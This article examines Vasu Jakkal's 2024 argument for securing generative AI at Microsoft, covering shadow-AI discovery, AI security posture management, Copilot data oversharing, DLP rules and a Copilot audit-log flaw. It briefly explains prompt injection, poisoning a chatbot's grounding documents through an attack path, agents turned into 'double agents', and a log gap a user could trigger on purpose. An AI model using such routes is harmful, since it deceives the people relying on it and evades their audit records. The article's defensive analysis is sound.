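# Vasu Jakkal on securing generative AI applications and data

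## What Jakkal argued in 2024

Generative AI applications send a user's request to a language model and return the answer it generates. Vasu Jakkal, who led the business side of Microsoft's security division, argued through 2024 that organizations could adopt these applications safely if they found out where people used them, protected the applications and the data flowing through them, and governed their use. She had a commercial stake in that argument. Her job covered the strategy and all the marketing of a $20 billion business, along with work on product plans, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal Reveals Security Leadership Role Departure*. She announced on 30 June 2026 that she was leaving Microsoft after six years, without naming her next role.

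### What the argument covers

A language model can't answer questions about a company's contracts or staff unless someone supplies that information. Many workplace applications therefore search the company's documents, copy the relevant passages into the model's prompt, and have the model answer from them. This practice, called grounding, makes the answers useful, but it also means that anything the search can reach may appear in an answer.

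Jakkal's argument covers three situations in which the customer has different degrees of control. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant (called Copilot for Microsoft 365 in early 2024), draws its answers from the emails, files and chats that the user is allowed to open. Microsoft runs the application, but the customer decides who may open what. With another company's tool, such as ChatGPT, the customer controls little beyond whether employees can reach it and what they may paste into it. An organization that builds its own application, such as a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from a cloud provider, is responsible for nearly everything, including the model's instructions, the data it can read and the settings of the cloud services around it.

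Securing AI is separate from using AI to do security work, which Jakkal promoted at the same events and often in the same speech. She called the pair "security for AI and AI for security" in CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026). Microsoft's main product for using AI in security work is Security Copilot, an assistant for security analysts. In Microsoft's randomized trials, experienced analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with it. Novices were 26% faster, and Microsoft (2023) reported that they were 44% more accurate, though Jakkal put the accuracy gain at 35% in an interview six months later. Neither trial measured whether a company's generative AI applications are themselves secure.

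### From November 2023 to November 2024

Microsoft introduced the first controls in November 2023 at Ignite, its yearly conference for business customers. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, which tracks the online services employees use, gained the ability to recognize more than 400 generative AI applications and block the risky ones. Microsoft Purview, a set of products for classifying, protecting and auditing data, got a preview of an "AI hub" that showed how many prompts employees sent to Copilot and what sensitive information they contained. Microsoft also promised similar insights for more than 100 popular consumer tools. It already briefly described the three-part scheme of understanding how people use generative AI, protecting its data and governing its use.

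On 13 March 2024 the scheme got its headings. They came well down in a post that was mainly about the launch of Security Copilot, where Microsoft set out what each one asks of a security team:

- Discover: look for risks such as leaks of sensitive data and employees' use of high-risk applications.
- Protect: guard the applications and the sensitive data they work on or generate, including prompts and responses.
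- Govern: keep logs of what people ask and receive, detect breaches of regulations or company policy, and investigate incidents.

The same post announced ready-made threat detections for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Up to this point, Microsoft had written about AI that its customers bought or their employees found on the web.

On 6 May, Microsoft's *New capabilities to help you secure your AI transformation* (2024) extended the argument to applications that customers build. The post is in the first person and invites readers to "join me" at the conference keynote Jakkal gave the next day, so the argument is hers. She calls for controls at every stage of an application's life, from development through deployment to operation. Microsoft Defender for Cloud would list the components of customers' applications and the weaknesses in their set-up (AI security posture management), and raise alerts on attacks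 while the applications ran. Purview gained reports on unlabelled files that Copilot draws on, and templates for checking compliance with rules such as the EU's AI Act. Microsoft described itself as the first security provider to offer all of this end to end. That claim is about the breadth of its product range, and the post gives no figures on how well the products stop leaks or attacks.

Jakkal gave the keynote, "Securing AI: What We've Learned and What Comes Next", on 7 May at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, a large annual security industry gathering. She presented the scheme as advice for any organization, without tying its steps to products. According to ITPro's *Microsoft security boss warns AI insecurity 'unprecedented' as tech goes mainstream* (2024), she advised organizations to discover all their uses of AI and map the risks, then protect those uses with data controls and "zero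 trust" (checking every request for access and granting as little as the task needs). She also advised them to govern AI use by setting policies according to risk, tracking compliance and educating users.

At Ignite on 19 November, Microsoft (2024) announced previews of further Purview controls, including rules to keep Copilot away from certain sensitive data and detection of risky AI use. Jakkal presented the day's announcements in an eleven-minute online session, according to Microsoft's conference programme. She also appeared in the opening keynote with Charlie Bell, then head of Microsoft's security division, and called security "job number one in the age of AI" (Microsoft, 2024).

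### Her reasons

Jakkal explained her position most fully in a conversation with two industry analysts at the RSA Conference. The analyst firm Futurum Group, which co-owns the programme, published it as *Security Above All Else* (2024). She began from the premise that staff will use AI whatever the policy: "they're going to use all kinds of tools." A security team that does not look for those tools gets shadow AI, which employees use for work without the organization's knowledge or approval. Discovery therefore comes first, because a team cannot label data for an application or keep logs of it without knowing that it exists.

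Jakkal's argument depends on that premise, because if an organization could reliably keep generative AI out, refusing it would be a serious option and the case for buying controls would be weaker. She told the analysts that customers can block a tool if they want to, but she argued that a general refusal would fail and would also deprive the organization of the benefits. In the keynote, she used this claim to describe the job of security staff. "You are the Yes for AI," she told them, the people who provide "a safe and secure space for exploration", according to ITPro.

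Her second reason was technical. Security teams have long defended identities, devices and networks, and generative AI adds prompts and models to the list. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an attacker who can get text into that stream can try to give the model instructions. In the keynote, Jakkal named this attack, prompt injection, along with model poisoning and training data risks. She told the analysts that data was among the biggest challenges, because if a file isn't labelled correctly, an AI tool may show it to an employee who should not have it. Faulty labels and permissions are an old problem, but the AI tool makes it easier for employees to come across such files by accident.

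In her keynote, Jakkal described governance more broadly than the product announcements did. "Governance is about human agency," she said, and she spoke of putting ethics and people first in deciding how to build, deploy and use AI. The March post describes governance in terms of logs, detected violations and investigations. Logs help people make such decisions and compliance templates show which rules apply, but Microsoft's products leave the customer to decide whether a particular use of AI is acceptable.

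Jakkal does not estimate the risk that remains after an organization has taken steps to discover, protect and govern. "Safely" could mean that leaks and attacks become rare, or only that they become visible, and these two meanings would justify quite different decisions about what data to let a model read.

### The figures behind the urgency

The November 2024 post supports the case with a survey. Microsoft wrote that over 95% of organizations were using or developing generative AI or planned to, and that 66% were choosing to develop several AI applications of their own. The first figure includes both companies with a working product and companies that only had plans, so it gives little idea of how many had anything to secure in 2024.

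The numbers come from Microsoft's white paper *Accelerate AI Transformation with Strong Security*, which describes 409 completed surveys from people who make decisions on IT, technology or data security at US companies with at least 1,000 employees. Microsoft ran the study with Answers Research in July 2024 and added 15 hour-long interviews at companies with 5,000 employees or more. The study did not cover small businesses, the general public or most of the world. But Microsoft's *Securing and governing data for the era of AI* (2025) describes what looks like the same July 2024 survey as multinational and names a different firm, MDC Research.

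In a later e-book, Microsoft describes the 66% as the share of organizations "developing or planning to develop" custom applications, which is a much weaker claim than that they had chosen to build several. The white paper also reports that 95% of respondents agreed that their company needs security measures for its AI applications in the next 12 to 24 months. This figure is easily confused with the 95% for adoption, but Microsoft notes beside the chart that it is based on 204 respondents who were developing their own application or planning to. Since 204 is half of 409, not two thirds, either only some of the builders were asked the question or the 66% has a different base. The survey supports the modest claim that generative AI was on the agenda of nearly every large US company whose IT staff took part.

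Microsoft's post attributed "37 new AI-related bills" that became law around the world in 2023 to the fast spread of AI. Its footnote cites a magazine article of 4 July 2023, which could not have counted laws for the whole year. The number matches Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, which counted 37 laws mentioning artificial intelligence passed across 127 countries in 2022. Most likely the post has the right number and the wrong year. If so, the causal claim also fails, because legislatures passed most of those laws before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The argument requires only that governments were writing more rules for AI, which they certainly were.

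Other numbers in her talks describe cybercrime in general. Jakkal told the RSA audience that attacks on identities had grown tenfold in a year and that cybercrime, if it were a country, would have the third-largest GDP in the world. The comparison probably goes back to a forecast by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, which Microsoft had cited in 2023, that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion by 2025. It is an odd comparison, because the forecast is of damage and GDP measures output. More importantly, none of these figures measures attacks on generative AI applications, which her products were meant to stop. Stolen passwords and ransomware would be just as common if companies didn't use chatbots.

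### Microsoft's own record, and the single supplier

By May 2024, repeated breaches had given people reason to question Microsoft's security advice. State-backed hackers had read US government email through a flaw in Microsoft's cloud. That spring, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major incidents, judged that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul, according to *Microsoft reshuffles security leadership as Gallot returns*. A Russian state group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard had also broken into the company's corporate email.

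Jakkal responded by describing the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme that Microsoft began in November 2023 and expanded just before the conference. She told the Futurum Group analysts that it has three principles: security in the design of every product, protections turned on by default, and continuous improvement in operations. Its six areas of work include identities and passwords, networks, and faster response to incidents. Each product line would get a deputy chief information security officer, pay would depend partly on security, and security would take priority over new features. She asked customers and partners "to hold us accountable".

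This is a reasonable but partial reply to the charge of neglect. These are commitments and inputs, as is the figure Microsoft gave that November, the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the programme. Outsiders would need evidence of outcomes to hold the company to account. In September 2026, Geller (2026) reported in *Accountability, oversight and AI* that company leaders say they are seeing results, but that is the company's assessment of itself. Better management at Microsoft would not by itself show that Purview or Defender can control what a language model does with a customer's files.

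Krista Macomber, one of the two analysts, raised the other objection, that customers might be relying too heavily on one vendor. Jakkal replied that using separate tools is worse, because short-staffed security teams spend their time connecting them, and attackers can use the gaps between them. Macomber mentioned a customer who had cut 40 tools to a little over 25 and still had too many to manage. Jakkal said that Microsoft's combined products cost 60% less than the separate ones a customer would otherwise need, and that more than 700,000 customers already used four or more of them. She added that other companies' tools can connect to the platform.

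The 60% is Microsoft's own number, and Jakkal gave no method for it. Her answer addresses cost and effort, but the worry about relying on one vendor is that everything can fail at once. A customer who uses Copilot with Purview and Defender gets the assistant, the permissions it obeys, the file labels and the security alerts from the same company. One mistake at Microsoft could weaken several of those layers together. Popularity doesn't reduce that risk, and it means the same mistake would expose more customers. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how badly a customer would otherwise manage 40 tools, and for a small security team Jakkal may well be right.

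### From applications to agents

By 2026 Jakkal was making the same case about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. In March Microsoft reworded the scheme as observe, govern and secure, and warned of "double agents", agents that attackers have turned against the organization they work for. "We cannot protect what we cannot see," Jakkal said at that month's RSA Conference, as quoted in ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026). This was nearly the same argument she had made for discovery. She also made a new point about identity, telling CRN in June that every agent needs its own identifier and permissions, because an agent that one employee shares with another might otherwise carry the first employee's access with it. Microsoft has kept the same direction since she left.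 Hayete Gallot, who took over the security business in February, is giving priority to products that help companies monitor their agents, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026).

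## Finding the AI an organization uses and builds

Before chatbots, security teams had trouble with shadow IT, in which employees kept work files in personal Dropbox accounts or ran projects in apps the IT department had never approved. Jakkal told the Futurum Group analysts that she saw "shadow IT coming back with shadow AI". Before deciding what to block, she wanted organizations to learn which tools their staff used, how heavily, and whether any were risky.

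The comparison fits the cause, because in both cases a free tool is easier to get than approval. The consequences can differ, since an employee can usually delete a file from an unapproved storage account, but text pasted into a chatbot may become training material for later models. Itamar Golan, co-founder of the AI security company Prompt Security, told VentureBeat that about 40% of the AI apps the company had catalogued train on users' data by default. His company sells protection against this risk, so the figure should be read with some caution.

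Development teams create a similar problem when they connect a rented model to company records without telling the security staff. Finding these applications takes a different tool from finding employees' chatbots, because they leave traces in cloud accounts and code rather than in web traffic.

### How Defender for Cloud Apps finds AI tools

Defender for Cloud Apps starts its search with logs from firewalls and proxies, which connect an office network to the internet and record the addresses that employees' computers contact. It can also use records from computers that run Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's device security software, so the search can include laptops outside the office. A parser for each brand of equipment extracts the useful fields, and the software compares them with a catalogue of more than 31,000 cloud apps. The resulting report lists the apps in use and the active users.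 Microsoft refreshes the data four times a day.

The report can only be as detailed as the logs. A security team with only Check Point firewall logs, for example, could see that a computer had reached an AI service, but not the user's name or how much data they uploaded.

Each app also gets a score, which Microsoft explains in *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*. The score draws on more than 90 factors in four groups: basic facts about the supplier, security, compliance with standards, and legal terms. Each factor gets 0 to 10 points, with yes-or-no factors getting either 0 or 10, and the total is a weighted average in which a high score is good. Customers can change the weights or override the score. The score rates the supplier, not how employees use the app, so a chatbot can be highly rated even if someone pastes a merger plan into it. The supplier's founding year also counts,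 which probably lowers the scores of young AI companies even if their security is good.

To block an app, an administrator tags it as "unsanctioned". If the customer has connected Defender for Endpoint, employees who try to open the app on an enrolled device see a block screen. A milder setting warns and educates users instead of blocking them. Practical 365's *Securing Microsoft 365 Data from Unauthorized Generative AI Applications* compares blocking apps one by one to "Whac-a-Mole" and explains how an administrator can have the software tag every new generative AI app automatically.

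### What it can miss

By default, the software cannot discover an app that is missing from the catalogue. This is a bigger problem with AI than with payroll software, because new AI tools appear so fast. Golan spoke of 50 new tools a day and more than 12,000 catalogued, compared with about 400 in Microsoft's catalogue about two years earlier. Microsoft warns that blocking may also work inconsistently if a supplier uses a web address that the catalogue lacks, such as one for an app's mobile version.

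AI use that bypasses both the organization's network and its enrolled devices leaves no record to analyze. An employee can photograph a document with a personal phone and give the picture to a chatbot over the mobile network, or send a file home and work on it there. When an employee uses ChatGPT on a work laptop, the log shows the visit but may not show whether they signed in with the company's account or their own. Cyberhaven, a security company cited by VentureBeat, found that 73.8% of workplace ChatGPT accounts were unauthorized.

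Discovery can also miss AI tools it should find. Long (2024), an administrator, reported in *Defender for Cloud Apps Generative AI Category* in June 2024 that the product had found over 100 apps in the organization but no generative AI, even after Long deliberately used ChatGPT and Google Gemini on an enrolled device. This is a single complaint, and the set-up may have been at fault. A customer can easily check for this by opening a known AI tool and seeing whether it appears in the report.

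Microsoft has since worked on some of these gaps. In March 2025 it released a filter in Entra Internet Access, its service for controlling web access, that lets customers set different rules for different staff. *Enhance AI security and governance across multi-model and multi-cloud environments* (LouAdesida, 2025) gives the example of letting a strategy team, but not accounts payable staff, experiment with consumer AI apps. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI end-to-end* (2026) announced Shadow AI Detection for the same service, due on 31 March 2026. It directly addresses the catalogue problem by looking for unknown AI applications in network traffic. Microsoft also promised a fuller inventory of the apps installed on devices, including AI-enabled ones, for May. The announcement has no figures on how many unknown apps the detector finds or misses, and a network detector can't detect AI use on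 a personal phone with a mobile connection.

### The 750,000 figure

In Microsoft's *Accelerate AI adoption with next-gen security and governance capabilities*, LouAdesida (2024) wrote that customers had used this product "to discover and secure more than 750,000 GenAI app instances". The post does not define "instance", but the word can't mean a distinct app, because the entire catalogue, which also covers webmail, accounting and much else, has only about 31,000 entries.

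Microsoft most likely counted each app once for every customer where it was found, so ChatGPT at 2,000 companies would count 2,000 times. With 400 generative AI apps in the catalogue, the total would reach 750,000 if the average app was found at about 1,900 customers. That is believable for a company with more than a million security customers, but Microsoft could instead have counted users or devices.

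Under any of these readings, the number measures how much AI the product found. The post's phrase "discover and secure" does not separate noticing an app from doing something about it. To estimate harm prevented, a reader would need to know how many of the instances involved sensitive data, how often customers intervened, and how often employees then switched to another tool. The number would also rise if shadow AI spread faster than customers could control it.

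### Listing the AI that developers build

In her post of 6 May 2024 for Microsoft, Jakkal wrote that security teams could now use AI security posture management (AI-SPM), a part of Defender for Cloud, to "identify their entire AI infrastructure".

AI-SPM scans a customer's connected cloud accounts, without installing anything on their machines, and lists the AI models and services it finds. It also checks code repositories and container images that developers have not yet put into use. In the repositories, it reads the files that tell a cloud provider how to set up a system, where one wrong line can leave an AI service open to the internet. In container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, it looks for AI libraries such as PyTorch and LangChain and checks them against public records of known flaws. The resulting inventory, which Microsoft's *AI security posture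 management* calls an AI bill of materials, includes the data that applications use for grounding.

The software then recommends repairs, such as moving an AI service to a private network address. Large organizations have more of these weaknesses than they can fix at once, so AI-SPM also uses attack path analysis to find combinations that would give an intruder a route to something valuable.

Shiran_H (2024), in *Secure your AI applications from code to runtime*, gives the example of a virtual machine, a computer rented in the cloud, that has known software flaws and permission to open a data store. The flaws are a routine finding, and the permission is normal because programs need data. But the data store is tagged as a grounding source for a generative AI application. Defender for Cloud connects these facts into one path, in which an intruder exploits a flaw to take over the virtual machine,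 then uses its permission to get into the data store.

If the machine has permission to write to the store, the intruder can alter the documents, which is the data poisoning that Shiran_H warns about. For example, if the application is a customer-service chatbot, the intruder could change the bank details on a payment page, and the chatbot would then give customers the wrong account number. Testing the model would not reveal the problem, because the model is working as designed. If the machine can only read the store, the intruder can still copy the documents without prompting the chatbot, so a filter on the chatbot's prompts and answers would not stop this.

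The security team can close this path by patching the machine or removing its access to the data store. Making the access read-only would prevent the tampering but not the copying. The analysis shows that someone could take this route, not that anyone has. It also works only if the software has correctly recognized the data store as a grounding source.

In May 2024, the AI-SPM preview discovered AI on Azure OpenAI Service, Azure Machine Learning and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. The word "entire" overstated that coverage. The general release on 19 November covered the same three services, but it included more of Bedrock's components and gave more detail about which datasets applications used for grounding.

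In March 2025 Microsoft extended AI-SPM to the full model catalogue of its Azure AI Foundry platform, including models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, and to customers' own models. It also announced a preview for Google's Vertex AI. Vertex support left preview on 25 November 2025, according to a copy of Microsoft's release notes on Devicebase. *Demystifying AI Security Posture Management* (chrisjeffreyuk, 2025) still listed it as a preview two weeks later, but the release notes are probably more reliable. AI-SPM now covers the main AI services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but it would still miss an application on a company's own servers, or in a cloud account that a team opened with a credit card and never connected to Defender.

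Jakkal advises customers to start with discovery, so the price of discovery tools matters. AI-SPM comes only with a paid plan, which cost $5.11 per billable resource per month in December 2025. Finding AI agents can cost more because, according to Miller (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft moved a range of agent features from Defender for Cloud Apps and Defender for Cloud to Agent 365, a separately licensed service, on 1 July 2026.

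### How common and how costly shadow AI is

In its March 2025 announcement, Microsoft cited a figure that 78% of AI users bring their own AI tools to work. The figure comes from the 2024 Work Trend Index, a survey of 31,000 people that Microsoft and LinkedIn published in May 2024, and is now mainly of historical interest. It is a share of people who already used AI, not of all employees. Bringing a tool to work doesn't always break a rule, since some employers allow it.

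In a later study, the consulting firm KPMG asked employees more directly about breaking rules. It found that 44% had used AI in ways that went against policies and guidelines, as chrisjeffreyuk reported in December 2025 without giving the sample size. Only 41% said that their organization had a policy on generative AI. Apparently more employees broke rules than had a generative AI policy, so either the two percentages have different bases or respondents were also thinking of general policies, such as those on confidential data.

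A late 2024 survey of 7,000 people by the security company CybSafe and the nonprofit National Cybersecurity Alliance came closer to measuring possible harm. About 38% of employees shared confidential data with AI tools without approval, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's account of the survey. All three surveys rely on self-reports, and employees may be reluctant to admit breaking rules. None measured how often the data reached someone who misused it.

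For IBM's latest annual breach study (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, examined 602 organizations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that shadow AI played a part in 43% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, whereas ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* described the earlier 20% as a share of the organizations surveyed. Since every organization in the study had a breach, the 43% can't be the rate among companies in general. Some of the increase may also have come from investigators getting better at noticing AI.

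Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, 8% more than the $4.99 million average for all breaches. The difference was smaller in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), $4.63 million against $4.44 million. Articles about that report often use a larger figure, $670,000, which is the extra cost for organizations with high levels of shadow AI. These are all correlations, and companies where employees use many unapproved tools may have more expensive breaches because they are larger or more careless in other ways.

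IBM's study also has evidence on the applications that companies build. More than 20% of the organizations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, and cloud misconfigurations, which AI-SPM looks for, were among the most common causes, at 27%. If the 27% is a share of those AI breaches, it represents roughly 35 organizations, which is enough to show that the problem exists but too few for detailed comparisons.

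Microsoft's announcements don't compare customers who use discovery tools with similar organizations that don't, so they can't show whether the tools reduce leaks. A study that includes only breached organizations can't show how many breaches a tool prevented. A fairer test would turn discovery on in some departments before others and count the leaks in both groups. Microsoft's case for these tools rests on Jakkal's reasoning that discovery has to come first.

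### Blocking and approved alternatives

Critics of blocking argue that it leads employees to use AI where their organization can't see it, and Microsoft's own staff partly agree. In *Discover, monitor and protect the use of Generative AI apps*, assafyatziv (2023) wrote that employees can move to other apps even if their organization blocks a common one. LouAdesida called blocking access for everyone "often too restrictive and impractical". Golan told VentureBeat that customers saw faster adoption and more trust once they offered AI through a managed channel instead of forbidding it. All three work for companies that sell ways to allow AI under supervision, and they rely on experience and opinion, not measurements of how many employees turn to AI on their phones after a block.

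Blocking still has some value even when determined employees can get around it. Copying a long contract into a chatbot takes seconds on a work laptop but is a nuisance on a phone, so a block probably stops much of the casual use. Employees are more willing to put up with the nuisance if they have no other way to get AI help, which is the best reason to provide an approved tool at the same time. The organization can then choose the supplier, settle in the contract whether the supplier may train on its data, and keep records. It also has to pay for the tool and make it good enough that people prefer it.

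Many organizations have not yet decided which AI tools to approve. In IBM's 2026 study, only 38% of organizations required IT approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). A sensible order would be to run discovery without blocking, offer an approved tool for the most common uses, and then block the riskiest apps. If AI traffic drops after a block, employees may have stopped using AI or switched to their phones. The discovery report will look the same in both cases, so the security team would need to ask employees, preferably anonymously.

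## Data oversharing in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Many companies offer Microsoft 365 Copilot as the approved alternative to shadow AI. Employees who use it don't have to paste company data into an outside chatbot, but it can show them sensitive company files that nobody meant them to see. According to John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, Microsoft considers this problem, known as data oversharing, one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

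### How a permitted answer can expose data

Many employees have permission to view far more data than anyone intended, and Copilot can draw on all of it. John blames sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that no one has reviewed in years.

Suppose a payroll clerk saves a spreadsheet of everyone's salary on a site in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing company files. The company had opened that site to all staff for an office move. For two years, nobody outside payroll knows the file is there. Then the company switches on Copilot, and an engineer preparing for a pay review asks it what senior engineers earn. Copilot searches everything the engineer has permission to open, finds the spreadsheet, copies the relevant rows into the model's prompt and answers with colleagues' names and salaries. Neither the engineer nor Copilot has bypassed any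 permissions.

The engineer could have found the same file by hand, but it might have taken hours of opening folders, and few people would bother. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told John that business systems assume "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". Copilot removes that friction without changing who has permission to open the files.

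Jakkal treated the problem mainly as one of labels when she warned the Futurum Group analysts about wrongly labelled files. She wanted AI tools to be "very aware of what data they should use and not". A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or email, which security tools use to decide what people may do with it. Faulty labels are only part of the cause, because an overly broad permission lets the engineer see the salaries. A label on the spreadsheet would help only if it restricted who could open the file, or if another control read it.

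### Finding the exposed files

Purview's AI Hub, which Microsoft expanded in preview in May 2024, showed how many people used AI applications, how risky those users were, and which unlabelled files Copilot had used. The salary spreadsheet would appear among those files only after Copilot had used it in an answer. Microsoft renamed the hub Data Security Posture Management for AI when it became generally available that November. The company now calls that version "classic" and offers a broader replacement in preview.

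Oversharing assessments, which Microsoft released in preview at the same time as the new name, can find the spreadsheet earlier. They scan files for sensitive data and identify SharePoint sites that too many people can access. LouAdesida recommended running them before and after a company switches on Copilot. The first assessment looks for unlabelled files that particular users are opening. The second shows which sensitive data has appeared in Copilot's answers, so administrators know which permissions to fix first.

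An early assessment should flag the office-move site if the scan recognizes the spreadsheet as sensitive. Software can spot a payment card number by its format, but salaries have no distinctive format. Unless the file also contains something easier to recognize, such as bank details, the company might need to define its own pattern for pay data.

### Closing access

Each assessment report includes suggested fixes. In a SharePoint access review, the site's owner checks who has access and removes those who don't need it. Entra ID Governance, part of Microsoft's identity software, can repeat such checks at regular intervals. Either would solve the problem in the example, because once the engineer loses access to the site, neither Copilot nor an old link will open the spreadsheet. But someone has to do the checks, and the person who set up a site for an office move may have left the company.

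A quicker option is Restricted Content Discoverability, which keeps a whole site out of Copilot's answers. Every customer with Microsoft 365 Copilot licences can use it, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The setting doesn't change permissions, so the engineer could still open the spreadsheet in SharePoint. Copilot would also stop using the harmless files on the site, such as the floor plans. The setting is therefore a good stopgap for a site full of legal documents, but inconvenient when only one file is sensitive.

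LouAdesida also recommended protecting the files themselves, either by applying a default label to everything on an overexposed site or by setting a policy that labels files automatically based on their contents.

### Keeping labelled files out of answers

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules stop people or software from using or sending sensitive data in forbidden ways. In November 2024, Microsoft previewed a DLP rule for Copilot that let an administrator exclude files with a chosen label from summaries and grounding. The preview worked only with Office files and PDFs in SharePoint, and only in Business Chat, the chat window that searches across a company's data.

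Suppose the clerk labels the spreadsheet "Highly Confidential", and an administrator writes a rule that blocks Copilot from using files with that label for everyone except the payroll team. When the engineer asks about pay, Copilot answers without the spreadsheet and adds a message that organizational policy excluded some relevant content. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows such a message and reports that companies can now link it to their own guidance explaining the block.

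The rule doesn't change who may open the file. Microsoft warns in its documentation that an excluded file can still appear among the answer's citations, although Copilot doesn't use its contents. So the engineer may see the spreadsheet's name and be able to click through to the salaries, unless the label itself also restricts access. This limit matters for companies that use DLP as a substitute for fixing permissions.

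Microsoft has widened the control considerably since the preview:

- In May 2025 it previewed DLP for Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to its Microsoft list of changes.
- In June 2025 it began the general release of the rule for labelled files, and a preview for labelled emails that covers only messages sent since 1 January 2025, as a Microsoft (2025) notice explains.
- In November 2025 it previewed rules that stop Copilot from answering when a user types sensitive data, such as a passport number, into a prompt. It scheduled Microsoft customers' general access for 31 March 2026.
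- In spring 2026 it started extending the file rule to labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever people store them, including on their own computers. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) put the end of that rollout in June.

According to the April 2026 documentation, DLP still excludes calendar invitations and can't scan files that users upload into prompts. In October, Bertram (2026) still listed uploads and citations among the leaks in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*.

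A more basic gap is that if the clerk never labels the spreadsheet, a rule for "Highly Confidential" files doesn't apply to it, and Copilot uses it as before. Bertram points out that administrators can't solve this with a rule covering all unlabelled files. Rules for recognizable data such as card numbers don't help either, because in Copilot they check what the user types, not what a stored file contains. Bertram also warns that a file may be labelled "Highly Confidential" when no Copilot rule refers to that label, so people assume a protection that hasn't been set up.

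Microsoft plans to narrow the gap in Cowork, another of its workplace AI products. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that a new control would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview has already classified them as sensitive. The control would still depend on Purview recognizing the salary data. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027, more than two years after the first DLP preview for Copilot.

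Bertram's guide includes a sensible check for any of these rules. An administrator asks Copilot a question before setting up the rule, saves the answer, and asks again once the rule is in force. Changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a rule tested right after it is saved may wrongly appear to have failed. The administrator should run the test from an ordinary employee's account, since an account in the payroll team would get the salaries with or without the rule.

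### Alerts, records and compliance

If the earlier controls miss the spreadsheet, Purview's Insider Risk Management may detect someone exploiting it. In November 2024 Microsoft previewed alerts for risky AI use, based on changes from a person's past behaviour. LouAdesida's example is a departing employee who suddenly enters many Copilot prompts containing sensitive data. The software can raise that person's risk level and automatically block them from the overexposed site.

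The engineer's single question about pay probably wouldn't trigger an alert, and a system that flagged every such question would give the security team too many false alarms. An engineer who had resigned and then asked for the salaries of one team after another might trigger one. By then Copilot would have answered at least some of the questions, so these alerts are better at limiting deliberate misuse than at preventing accidental exposure.

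The governance part of Jakkal's scheme relies on records. Copilot's audit log should show who asked a question, when they asked it, and which files Copilot used, so the company could find out who else had received the salaries. Since November 2024, customers have also been able to set a retention period for Copilot conversations that is separate from the one for Teams chats. A company might keep an executive's Copilot conversations for several years and delete those of other employees after one year.

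Keeping everything has a legal drawback. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports the law firm Redgrave's concern that if a record shows Copilot consulted a file, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file as relevant evidence.

Microsoft also sells templates for checking compliance with the EU AI Act and three voluntary standards: the US government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001 and ISO 23894. Each template lists the controls a company needs, explains how to test them, and calculates a score from the recorded progress. A company could work through a template and still have its salary spreadsheet open to all staff. LouAdesida wrote that using the templates "does not guarantee compliance" and advised customers to consult lawyers.

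### The billion audited interactions

In November 2024 Microsoft wrote that Purview had "audited more than a billion Copilot interactions", citing its earnings release of 30 October. "Audited" here most likely means that the software saved a record of each interaction that an investigator could look up later, not that someone examined the records.

The figure shows that customers used Copilot heavily and that the logging worked at a large scale. It does not measure how many answers contained data the user should not have had, how often anyone read the records, or whether any company changed a permission as a result. The engineer's question about salaries would add one to the total, as would a request to summarize a meeting.

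By March 2026, Microsoft said its security business "helps protect" 24 billion Copilot interactions. The growth probably reflects heavier use of Copilot. The new verb is stronger than the old one but adds no evidence of protection.

### The audit log that left out files

Some of those records were incomplete. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without the audit log showing that it had used the file. He found the flaw by accident while testing a product that relied on the log. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that the gap could occur by chance and that a user could also cause it deliberately.

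Microsoft told Korman on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". It declined to assign a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track software flaws, because customers didn't have to install anything. It also told him it had no plans to disclose the problem. Korman accepts that withholding the number fitted Microsoft's policy but argues that customers needed to know, because some must keep complete records of who has seen medical or other personal data.

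Korman's argument is stronger. An automatic fix protects later records, but an investigator who relies on an older log needs to know that Copilot may have accessed a file even if the log doesn't name it. In the salary example, the company might have searched the log for the spreadsheet, found nothing, and wrongly concluded that nobody had seen it.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the fix in August 2025 and found that the log now listed the files Copilot had reviewed. But Korman reports that Bargury had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. If so, the gap already existed when Microsoft announced its billion audited interactions, and an unknown number of those records may lack file names.

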